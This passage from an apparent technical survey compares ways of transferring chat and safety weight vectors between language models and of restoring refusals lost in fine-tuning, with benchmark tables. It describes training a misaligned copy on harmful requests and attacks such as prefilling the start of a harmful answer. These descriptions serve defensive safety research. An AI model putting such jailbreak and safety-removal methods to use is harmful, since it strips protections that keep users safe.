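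Other work supports the idea that languages share part of the mechanism behind refusals. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that training only the safety neurons that languages have in common, on English data, also made vision-language models safer in languages absent from that training. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) uses task vectors and works with whole layers to try to move safety between languages. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) finds a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English or Arabic, uses it to edit the weights, and tests the result in both languages. The strength of the transfer varied between models and was weaker in Yi-6B-Chat, particularly on Arabic prompts, where the model had been less safe from the start.

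## Moving the vector to a newer base model or a specialist model

An aligned model goes out of date when its base model changes. The change may be a new release, as when Meta followed Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, or the developer's own training on medical papers, news or company code. The developer can repeat the instruction and preference training that turned the old base into an aligned model, but this post-training is expensive, and companies rarely publish the data. Meta used about ten million hand-annotated examples for Llama 3, as Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) note in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*. The alternative is to add the old chat vector to the new base, which takes little compute. Papers also call this vector an instruction residual, parameter delta, diff vector or alignment vector, but they all compute it by the same subtraction.

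### Updating the base model or the aligned model

A developer with new text could also train the aligned model on it directly. Jindal and colleagues compared the two routes using about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024. They trained both Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version on up to a billion tokens of this news, then added the original chat vector to the updated base:

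| Model | IFEval, strict | GSM8K | GSM8K, strict marking | MMLU | Average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct | 35.3% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Instruct, then news | 22.6% | 68.0% | 55.4% | 65.5% | 58.0% |
| Base, then news | 9.8% | 47.1% | 39.0% | 63.6% | 51.4% |
| Base, then news, then chat vector | 37.5% | 73.2% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 63.1% |

Training the Instruct model on news eroded its ability to follow instructions, and more news did more damage. The paper reports that adding the chat vector gained 4 points after training on 500 million tokens and 5 points after a billion, but these gains are relative to the damaged model. The average was only 0.2 points higher than the original Instruct model's. Scores generally recovered, except on GSM8K under strict marking. The model with the vector scored much higher there under lenient marking, so it probably solved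 the problems but gave its answers in the wrong format.

Without the news training, adding the chat vector to the base model would give exactly the original Instruct model. The experiment therefore tests how much training on a billion tokens of news disturbs that model, which turned out to be very little. None of the nine benchmarks measures refusals or knowledge of the news.

In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for new knowledge by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.1 on a document it had not seen, adding the chat vector and asking 60 questions about the document. The original Instruct models answered none correctly, while the updated 8B and 70B models both scored 76.7%. The 8B model followed instructions as well as before, but its score fell from 69.5% to 60.4% for programming and from 67.9% to 56.5% for calling software functions. The 70B model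 lost about one point for programming and about four for calling functions.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

A company with a private programming language cannot expect a public model to have been trained on it. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) used two young public languages, Gleam and MoonBit, as stand-ins for private ones. They translated three sets of programming problems into both languages and counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test. On the hardest set, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B Instruct solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either language.

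The team trained base models on the little material available, 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit, using LoRA. They then added the difference between the published instruct and base models. For comparison, they fine-tuned the 32B Instruct model on functions paired with descriptions:

| Model | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hardest set | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hardest set |
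|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B Instruct, fine-tuned | 24.7% | 3.0% | 34.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B base, further pretrained | 33.0% | 12.5% | 41.6% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus chat vector | 56.2% | 26.1% | 50.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 8B base, further pretrained | 18.6% | 4.4% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| The same, plus chat vector | 51.9% | 22.3% | 44.4% | 19.8% |

Part of the advantage over fine-tuning comes from the data. Pretraining can use whole files and documentation, but fine-tuning needs functions with descriptions, which left only 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit. The instruct version of Qwen3 8B is a reasoning model, so its vector also carries reasoning ability, which may explain some of the model's large gains in Gleam.

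Adding the vector to Qwen3 8B raised the number of MoonBit solutions with syntax errors from 545 to 1,863, even though the model solved more problems on two of the three sets. In the 32B model, that number fell from 645 to 171. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the smaller model has too little capacity to keep the new grammar while gaining the other abilities. They tested only code, so a company using this method would still have to test refusals.

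### Safety and knowledge in medical and financial models

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses two public models that another team had made by training Llama 3 8B further on medicine and on finance. Its method, MergeAlign, adds a domain vector (specialist minus base) and an alignment vector (Llama 3 Instruct minus base) to the base model. Since the base plus the domain vector is the specialist model, this is the chat vector procedure with a coefficient of 1. Smaller coefficients on either vector gave worse results.

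For safety, the team used 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of potentially harmful questions, and 659 red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. Other language models judged the responses. For knowledge, they averaged five benchmarks in each field. They also tried ordinary preference training on the specialists, using LoRA and 7,000 examples:

| Model | Knowledge | Safe, BeaverTails | Safe, red team |
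|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, tested on medicine | 58.1% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Medical model | 61.4% | 67.8% | 29.7% |
| Medical model, preference training | 59.8% | 81.5% | 45.8% |
| Medical model, chat vector | 61.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, tested on finance | 70.8% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Financial model | 74.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% |
| Financial model, preference training | 74.1% | 83.7% | 49.6% |
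| Financial model, chat vector | 74.1% | 99.7% | 97.9% |

On the red-team prompts, the vector closed about 99% of the safety gap between the medical model and Llama 3 Instruct, and 98% of the gap for the finance model. The average knowledge score fell by less than half a point in both fields. The preference training was a small run, so it is a weak baseline. When the team trained all the medical model's weights instead of an adapter, the share of safe responses on BeaverTails rose to 89.6%, but the knowledge score fell to 58.6%.

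Some individual test scores changed more than the averages. The financial model's score on ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, dropped from 74.4% to 67.6%, while its score for judging the sentiment of financial news rose from 65.6% to 74.3%. A developer who needs one skill should test that skill, because the average for the whole field can stay level while the skill declines.

Thakkar and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, but one of their examples suggests it could matter. The medical model gives several methods when asked how to make a walkway slippery, while the version with the vector responds with a warning against doing it. That counts as an improvement in safety, but the question could have an innocent purpose.

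With Qwen2.5 7B, adding the chat vector made a programming model safer with little loss in performance, but made a mathematics model both worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, though this does not obviously explain why safety also fell. Randomly dropping half the entries of the vectors before adding them improved both scores somewhat, but the merge still did not work for the mathematics model.

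### From one release to the next

Moving a vector between releases is a harder test, because the developer of the new base may have changed far more than a short run of continual pretraining would. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added the Llama 3 8B chat vector to the Llama 3.1 8B base, and so did the teams led by Jindal and Cao. In the table, MATH is a set of competition problems:

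| Test | Study | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base plus Llama 3 vector | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Jindal and colleagues | 35.3% | 7.0% | 29.4% | 35.5% |
| IFEval | Cao and colleagues | 66.2% | 32.3% | 72.3% | 71.5% |
| IFEval | Lin and colleagues | 76.6% | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K | Jindal and colleagues | 75.1% | 50.1% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| GSM8K | Cao and colleagues | 81.4% | 50.0% | 78.5% | 84.2% |
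| GSM8K | Lin and colleagues | 81.1% | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| MATH | Cao and colleagues | 27.6% | 11.3% | 28.9% | 49.7% |
| MATH | Lin and colleagues | 28.8% | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |

The studies used different prompts and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. All three found that the old vector makes the new base model follow instructions well. Cao and colleagues found that the 70B base model with the old vector reached, on average, about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance.

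On MATH, however, the combined model scored almost the same as Llama 3 Instruct and about 20 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct. Meta had improved the post-training between the releases, and the old vector does not include those improvements. The combined model may likewise refuse roughly what Llama 3 Instruct refuses and miss any later improvements, but this is a guess, because none of the three comparisons includes a safety score.

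A developer can also move a newer vector to an older base, which is useful when the older base has valuable specialist training. Lin and colleagues call this backporting. With the Llama 3.1 vector, the Llama 3 base scored 44.7% on MATH, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3 Instruct, but it scored lower than Instruct on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (25.9% compared with 31.5%). Jindal and colleagues tried the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 vectors on DocChat, a version of Llama 3 8B that Cerebras had fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. The first raised DocChat's strict IFEval score from 20.9% to 32.9%, and the second raised it to 39.7%. The paper's benchmarks did not include questions about documents, so the effect on DocChat's speciality is unknown.

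The effects of preference training transfer too, which matters because developers often use it to teach refusals. Lin and colleagues took the vector from each post-training stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model made from Llama 3.1 8B, and added it to the Llama 3 base. The base model's IFEval score rose from 34.5% to 69.1% with the vector from supervised training on example answers, and to 82.9% with the vector that also included preference training.

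A specialist vector can also be moved to a newer base model. Cao and colleagues took a medical model built from Llama 3 8B, subtracted the Llama 3 base and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base. Across six medical subjects, the new model averaged 89.8%, compared with 93.0% for the original medical model and 77.5% for Llama 3 Instruct. The IFEval score rose from 52.3% to 75.4%. When they combined half of the medical vector with half of the Llama 3.1 chat vector, IFEval rose further, to 82.3%, but the medical average fell to 84.1%.

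Cao and colleagues also propose a way to predict the result before building the model:

predicted score = new base's score + (old aligned model's score − old base's score)

Across more than 500 results at each model size, the formula's predictions accounted for over 99% of the variation in actual scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, it predicts 11.3 + 27.6 − 10.4 = 28.5%, and the actual score was 28.9%. But on IFEval it predicts 58.5%, and the actual score was 72.3%. The overall fit can be high despite errors this large because scores range from near zero to over 90%, so the formula is only a rough guide for any one test.

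### When two base models are close enough

The method worked much less well on small Qwen models. When Jindal and colleagues added the Qwen2.5 1.5B vector to the Qwen2 base, the average score rose only from 48.1% to 48.5%, while Qwen2 Instruct scored 49.7%. Adding the Qwen2 vector to the Qwen2.5 base raised the score from 51.2% to 51.4%, while Qwen2.5 Instruct scored 53.7%. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the models' small size limited the gains, but the two releases may also have differed too much.

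Lin and colleagues separated distance from size by using five checkpoints (saved copies) from the pretraining of a single model, OLMo 2 7B. Three came from the first stage, on general web text, and two from a shorter second stage with more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting vector to the other four. The table gives GSM8K scores, with the checkpoints in order of training:

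| Vector from | Added to 1 (web) | Added to 2 (web) | Added to 3 (web) | Added to 4 (second stage) | Added to 5 (second stage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 13.2% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 19.0% | – | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 14.3% | 25.0% | – | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 11.8% | 18.0% | 22.6% | – | 77.1% |
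| Checkpoint 5 | 11.9% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 72.9% | – |
| Its own fine-tuning | 45.1% | 50.7% | 60.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

Vectors helped when transferred within a stage but mostly failed between stages, sometimes badly. Adding the first checkpoint's vector to the last checkpoint cut its score from 65.5% to 19.6%. All five checkpoints come from one training run, so a common ancestor is not enough to make a transfer work.

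Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected models, which means that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. For models A and B, let L be the loss on held-out text and t a fraction between 0 and 1. The height of the barrier between them is the largest value, over all t, of

L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)]

To check whether two base models are linearly connected, one can blend their weights at t = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and measure each blend's loss on the same text. The models are linearly connected if no blend's loss is much higher than the weighted average of the two original models' losses.

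Lin and colleagues inferred connectivity from which checkpoints' vectors improved other checkpoints, without making this measurement. The third checkpoint's vector improved both second-stage models by four to five points, but neither of their vectors improved the third checkpoint. Connectivity cannot explain this difference, because the line between two models is the same in both directions. Lin and colleagues also found that stronger base models make better use of a transferred vector, which may explain the difference. A low barrier is a good reason to try a transfer but does not guarantee success. Because merging two 8B models takes only a few minutes, a developer can also build the combined model and test its refusals directly.

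Instruction following seems to transfer between more distant models than mathematical skill does. When Lin and colleagues added the full chat vector from the finished OLMo 2 to the third checkpoint, IFEval rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the 75.6% of OLMo 2 Instruct. GSM8K rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, far below the Instruct model's 85.3%. A much earlier checkpoint, which scored at chance (25%) on the four-option MMLU questions, gained almost nothing from the same vector. Refusals may transfer more like instruction following than like mathematics, but these tests did not cover them.

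A poor transfer can still be a useful starting point for training. The last OLMo checkpoint scored 19.6% with the first checkpoint's vector. Fine-tuning it on the mathematics examples then raised its score to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning without the vector.

### Models that do not line up

Re-basin methods are for models whose hidden units are in different orders. They reorder one model's units to match the other's, then reorder the vector the same way. In the earlier two-weight example, the base models had weights (1.0, 2.0) and (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying the weights in the same position and adding the products gives 4 in the original order and 5 after swapping the first model's units. The higher total means the swapped order is the better match, so the method also swaps the chat vector's entries.

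In a full network, reordering the outputs of one layer also requires reordering the inputs of the next. If P is the matrix that reorders the units of layer ℓ, the new weights are

W′ℓ = PWℓ and W′ℓ₊₁ = Wℓ₊₁Pᵀ

This is harder in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because their attention layers have several parallel heads, and a careless reordering mixes units from different heads. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) introduced TransFusion, a method that avoids this mixing and needs no data. It first pairs whole heads by comparing their singular values, which stay the same when a matrix's rows and columns are reordered. It then reorders units within each pair and makes matching changes to the connections that carry a layer's input past it.

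TransFusion, which reorders a fine-tuning vector before adding it to the target model, was tested on two versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On satellite photographs, the target model's accuracy was 49.0%. Adding the vector without reordering lowered it by 7.6 points, while adding the reordered vector raised it by 5.0. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell by 22.0 points without reordering and rose by 3.6 with it. These gains are small, given that the fine-tuned source models scored well above 95% on both tasks. TransFusion also improved the accuracy of text classifiers by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but it was not tested on refusals.

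Reordering cannot help when one model's layers are wider than the other's. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, therefore match the models' internal activations instead of their weights. Their method, Theseus, runs both models on the same small set of inputs and records what goes into and comes out of each layer. Let H_A and H_B be the recorded activations of the source and target models. Theseus finds the rotation T that brings H_A T as close as possible to H_B, using a standard matrix decomposition:

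H_AᵀH_B = UΣVᵀ, and T = UVᵀ

It does this once for a layer's inputs and once for its outputs. If τ_A is the source model's weight difference for that layer, the version for the target is

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

When the target is wider, this keeps the vector's size unchanged. In a test with a wider version of CLIP, the target averaged 58.8% on eight image-classification tasks before transfer. Padding the vector with zeros gave 58.5%, and Theseus gave 66.6% with two batches of inputs. Fine-tuning the target directly gave 90.4%, so Theseus achieved about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) also reports transfer between CLIP models of different widths, with as few as ten example inputs, and from the language model T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large.

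These width-transfer experiments tested classification and similar tasks, not refusals. If refusals transferred no better than the image tasks did with Theseus, the target model would still answer most of the harmful requests that a properly aligned version would refuse.

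## Adding a safety vector back after fine-tuning

A chat vector suits a model that has never had safety training. An aligned model that has been fine-tuned already contains the chat vector in its weights. Adding it again would double the changes that taught the model to follow instructions as well as those that taught it to refuse. Such a model needs a vector that mainly affects refusals.

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) described a way to build a safety vector. They named the method RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic".

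### Separating refusals from helpfulness

To isolate the refusals, one would subtract from the aligned model a version with all of its helpfulness and none of its refusals, but developers rarely publish one. Bhardwaj and colleagues made an approximate version by training a copy of the aligned model to comply with harmful requests. Earlier work by two of them had found that such training removes refusals but leaves general abilities mostly intact. The vector is then

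safety vector = aligned model − misaligned copy

Ilharco and colleagues had used the same idea when they trained GPT-2 on toxic comments and reversed the resulting change. Making a model unsafe takes much less data than making it safe, and the team behind the safety vector used only 100 harmful questions. They computed one vector for models fine-tuned with LoRA and another for models whose weights were all trained, then reused both for every task.

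The vector is only an estimate. Any other effect of the harmful training, such as a change in tone, also ends up in it.

### How much to add

Let A be the aligned weights, S the safety vector and T the change that fine-tuning would make if it taught the task without affecting safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that real fine-tuning also removes some amount λ of the safety vector. The fine-tuned weights F are then

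F = A + T − λS

Adding the safety vector with coefficient γ gives

F + γS = A + T − (λ − γ)S

The repaired model therefore has a remaining safety deficit of (λ − γ) times the vector. If γ equals λ, the repair is perfect. The earlier two-weight model shows the arithmetic, with an invented misaligned copy, T = (0.1, 0.3) and λ = 0.6:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 1.5 | 1.8 |
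| Misaligned copy | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Safety vector | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ideal fine-tuned model | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Actual fine-tuned model | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| Repaired with γ = 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.12 |
| Repaired with γ = 1 | 1.68 | 2.02 |

In practice, λ is unknown and can't be calculated from the weights. The actual update in the table, (−0.02, 0.42), equals (0.1, 0.3) minus 0.6 times the safety vector, but it also equals (0, 0.4) minus 0.1 times the safety vector. Only testing the model's behaviour can show how much safety it has lost, so the owner has to choose γ by experiment.

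If γ is larger than λ, the repaired model has more of the safety vector than the ideal one and will probably refuse too often, including when requests are harmless. A large excess can also break the model, because the effects of weight changes are roughly additive only when the changes are small. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, saw this when they added a similar vector at full strength to a medical version of Llama 3.2 3B. The model then refused only 13.5% of harmful prompts, far fewer than before the repair, and its score on a medical exam with four-option questions fell from about 51% to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

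### Dropping part of the fine-tuning update

RESTA has an optional step called DARE ("drop and rescale"), introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2023, which applies to the fine-tuning update (F − A), not to the safety vector. DARE sets each entry of the update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.3, the value in the RESTA experiments, an update with ten entries of 0.07 would on average lose three of them, and the other seven would become 0.10, keeping the total at 0.7.

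Yu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning updates are so redundant that a model can lose most of their entries and still perform its task. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that zeroing some entries leaves fewer changes to interfere with the safety vector. But the rescaling keeps the expected update the same, including the part that removes safety, so there is no obvious reason for DARE to restore refusals by itself, and in their tests it mostly didn't.

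### RESTA's results after harmless fine-tuning

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on five harmless datasets: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming problems, and school mathematics. They repaired every model with γ = 0.5. To measure safety, they wrote CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.18% of the questions. The table shows the rates before and after RESTA with DARE:

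| Fine-tuning data | LoRA, before | LoRA, after | All weights, before | All weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 36.03% | 12.73% | 28.87% | 4.75% |
| Hindi instructions | 21.16% | 4.57% | 8.04% | 1.27% |
| English instructions | 33.21% | 12.27% | 33.98% | 10.17% |
| Programming | 46.39% | 20.15% | 26.98% | 3.67% |
| Mathematics | 31.07% | 11.15% | 12.91% | 1.82% |
| Average | 33.57% | 12.17% | 22.16% | 4.34% |

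The average recovery fraction is 1 − (12.17 − 2.18)/(33.57 − 2.18), or about 68%, for LoRA and about 89% for full fine-tuning. Nearly all of this recovery came from the safety vector. Without DARE, the fractions are still 65% for LoRA and 87% for full fine-tuning, while DARE without the vector lowered the average unsafe rates only to 31.5% and 22.0%, respectively.

CATQA is not an independent test of the method, because the 100 questions behind the safety vector came from it. The team chose questions that a fine-tuned model had answered unsafely, so the vector's training covered some of the hardest cases in the test. The other three benchmarks are therefore more informative:

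| Benchmark | Original | LoRA, before | LoRA, after | All weights, before | All weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 8.6% | 16.5% | 3.7% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 18.6% to 5.1%, is the average of these three benchmarks for LoRA and excludes CATQA. This is a recovery of about 79%, so the vector works on questions from outside its training set. For full fine-tuning, the paper reports a fall from 9.2% to 1.5%, but its averages for AdversarialQA and DangerousQA do not match the individual results. The table uses recalculated averages, which give an overall fall from 10.9% to 2.3% with DARE, or to 2.0% without it.

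The repair cost little task performance:

| Task | Original | LoRA | LoRA, repaired | All weights | All weights, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese reasoning | 61.4% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| Hindi inference | 35.6% | 41.5% | 40.7% | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| English reasoning | 87.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Programming | 11.6% | 15.9% | 15.2% | 18.3% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics | 22.7% | 26.4% | 25.5% | 31.4% | 32.8% |

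Bhardwaj and colleagues report that adding the safety vector without DARE lowers scores by an average of 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full fine-tuning, relative to the fine-tuned score. The same calculation with DARE gives 2.7% and 1.1%. These losses look larger when compared with the gains from fine-tuning. LoRA training improved Chinese reasoning by 3.6 points, and adding the vector with DARE removed 2.0 of them. But some of the differences are too small to mean much. The 1.8-point drop in programming is three of the test's 164 problems.

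The team also varied γ for a model fine-tuned on Chinese. As γ increased, safety rose steadily to the level of the original Llama 2, and task performance stayed close to its starting point up to about γ = 1. The fixed value of 0.5 may therefore have been too low for some of the LoRA models. The team did not measure over-refusal, the most likely drawback of a higher coefficient.

### Weaker recovery in Chinese and Vietnamese

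Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated CATQA into Chinese and Vietnamese and tested the models they had fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions, this time without DARE. The original Llama 2 was already less safe in both languages than in English:

| Test language | Training | Original | Before repair | After repair | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | LoRA | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 60% |
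| Vietnamese | All weights | 10.2% | 45.5% | 24.1% | 61% |
| Chinese | LoRA | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% | 44% |

The table omits full fine-tuning tested in Chinese because the paper's figures for it after repair are identical to those for LoRA tested in Vietnamese, probably by mistake. In each remaining case, the repaired model still answered about a quarter or more of the harmful questions. A safety vector built mainly from English examples evidently helps in other languages, but a model owner who tests the repair only in English would overestimate how well it works.

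### Later tests on other models

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that compares many repair methods on the same fine-tuned models and tests. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on up to five harmless datasets and measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful prompts. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 points, while training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3 4B and 64.5 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

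SafeTune makes its safety vector in the opposite way to RESTA. Instead of training the aligned model to misbehave, Seth and colleagues gave it extra preference training and then subtracted the original aligned weights. They illustrate the repair with four cases, in which a higher rate means more refusals of harmful prompts:

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Recovery |
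|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 84% |

The recovery fraction is meaningless for the mathematics model because it had lost only 2.8 points. Its repaired version refused far more than the original, which suggests the vector overshot, although some of the extra refusals may be welcome. In the other cases, the vector recovered about as much as RESTA did in Llama 2.

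RESTA itself did poorly in SafeTune's medical test, for which Seth and colleagues had trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. They tuned the coefficient separately for each method:

| Model | Refused, HarmBench | Refused, AdvBench | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Plain safety vector, coefficient 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
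| RESTA, coefficient 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |

RESTA recovered only 8% of the lost refusals on HarmBench and made the model less safe on AdvBench. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the library appears to build all repairs of this type from the preference-trained vector rather than from a misaligned copy. But the result does show that success on Llama 2 with one fixed coefficient does not guarantee success elsewhere.

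Repairing a model can also restore its general refusals without restoring the ones that matter most for its job. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions and then repaired its weights. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful prompts rose from 87.5% to 93.5%, higher than before fine-tuning. On prompts that invited it to break fair-lending rules, it still cited characteristics such as sex or religion 91.7% of the time, compared with 95.8% before the repair and 66.7% before fine-tuning. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, so the repair may have changed only one answer.

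### Comparison with retraining

Adding a vector takes seconds, but retraining often restores more safety. In SafeTune's four cases, repeating the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects safety gave refusal rates of 89% to 95%, and training the finished model to avoid harmful answers gave 83% to 99%. Both methods took much longer than adding a vector. Refusal rates well above the original model's may again reflect over-refusal.

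Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repaired Llama 3.1 8B by training after harmless fine-tuning had raised its unsafe rate on AdvBench from 1.4% to 25.5%. Their method uses a kind of arithmetic too, but on the models' outputs. It trains the damaged model to imitate a teacher whose scores for each possible next token are

1.2 × aligned model's scores − 0.2 × base model's scores

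The teacher therefore amplifies the changes made by alignment. In harmful contexts, further penalties reduce the probability of tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. The repair cut the unsafe rate to 1.0%, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA, which projects the fine-tuning update instead of adding a vector.

The gap was wider when an attacker wrote the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue. This attack succeeded 44.5% of the time after the training-based repair and 73.4% after Safe LoRA, compared with 47.4% before any fine-tuning. A model that refuses plain requests again may still be easier to manipulate than it was before fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test RESTA against this attack.

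Whether to add a safety vector depends partly on what data the owner has, because a short training job on safety examples is a strong alternative for an owner who can run one. Guo and colleagues reversed the damage from fine-tuning with 10 to 50 such examples. They also found that starting the damaged model's answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" greatly reduced its compliance with harmful requests. This lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one setup and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

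### Averaging with the model before fine-tuning

The simplest repair, used in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024), is to average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. This requires no safety vector or harmful data. Like ElChat's merging step, it scales the update: if α is the share of the fine-tuned model, the result is A + α(F − A), or A + αT − αλS in RESTA's notation. Averaging therefore shrinks the safety deficit and the useful task change by the same factor. With α = 0.5, the fine-tuned model in the two-weight example moves from (1.48, 2.22) to (1.49, 2.01), halfway back to the aligned model, so one might expect it to lose half of what it had learned.

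Farn and colleagues found that it usually lost nothing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on four harmless tasks, chose α by task performance on held-out data, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The original model complied with 1.2% of the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI:

| Task | Task score: original, fine-tuned, averaged | Attack success: fine-tuned | Attack success: averaged | Recovery |
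|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61, 0.68, 0.69 | 14.8% | 6.4% | 62% |
| Medical advice | 0.52, 0.57, 0.57 | 38.9% | 4.1% | 92% |
| Programming | 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 | 11.7% | 4.3% | 71% |
| Calling software functions | 0.93, 0.96, 0.96 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 45% |

This works because task performance and safety respond differently to the size of the update. In the medical model, most of the task gain was present at an α of 0.5 or 0.6, while the attack success rate kept rising beyond that. This pattern may not hold for every task. One that needs the whole update, such as learning a new language, could lose a good deal of performance when the update is scaled down.

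More complex merging methods did not clearly help. The attack success rate was 23.4% after blending the medical model with DARE and 24.3% after blending along an arc, compared with 4.1% for the plain average. Model Stock, which combines three fine-tuned versions with the original, reached 2.1% but lost part of the task gain.

The averaged model's weights lie between those of the original and fine-tuned models, but its behaviour may fall outside their range. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.9% to 9.8%, and averaging lowered it to 1.9%, below the original rate. Farn and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the lower rate is a real improvement. For Gemma 2B, averaging lowered the rate from 7.0% to 4.6%, still above the original 3.0%.

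If the owner still has the original model, averaging its weights with the fine-tuned model's is a sensible first attempt. RESTA is better when shrinking the fine-tuning update would reduce task performance too much, because it keeps the task change and adds only the estimated safety correction.

### Safety Arithmetic

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, combined an edit to the weights with steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it runs. They also train a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers, but they subtract in the other order to get a harm vector:

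harm vector = misaligned copy − aligned model

This vector is RESTA's safety vector with the sign reversed, so subtracting it from the fine-tuned model is the same as adding the safety vector. Hazra and colleagues, however, keep only the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. In their tests, keeping more entries noticeably lowered the model's general knowledge score.

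The steering vector is computed from about 30 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. The model processes each question with both answers, and its activations at the last token are recorded in every layer. The steering vector v is the main direction of the differences between the safe and harmful activations. While the model runs, each activation h is replaced with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the result is rescaled to the original length of h.

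They tested both parts on three public models, two trained for mathematics and one for programming. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench:

| Repair | WizardMath | LlamaMath | EvolCodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 56.7% | 92.2% |
| Subtract whole harm vector | 50.8% | 36.0% | 59.8% |
| Subtract largest 10% of entries | 51.4% | 20.0% | 62.1% |
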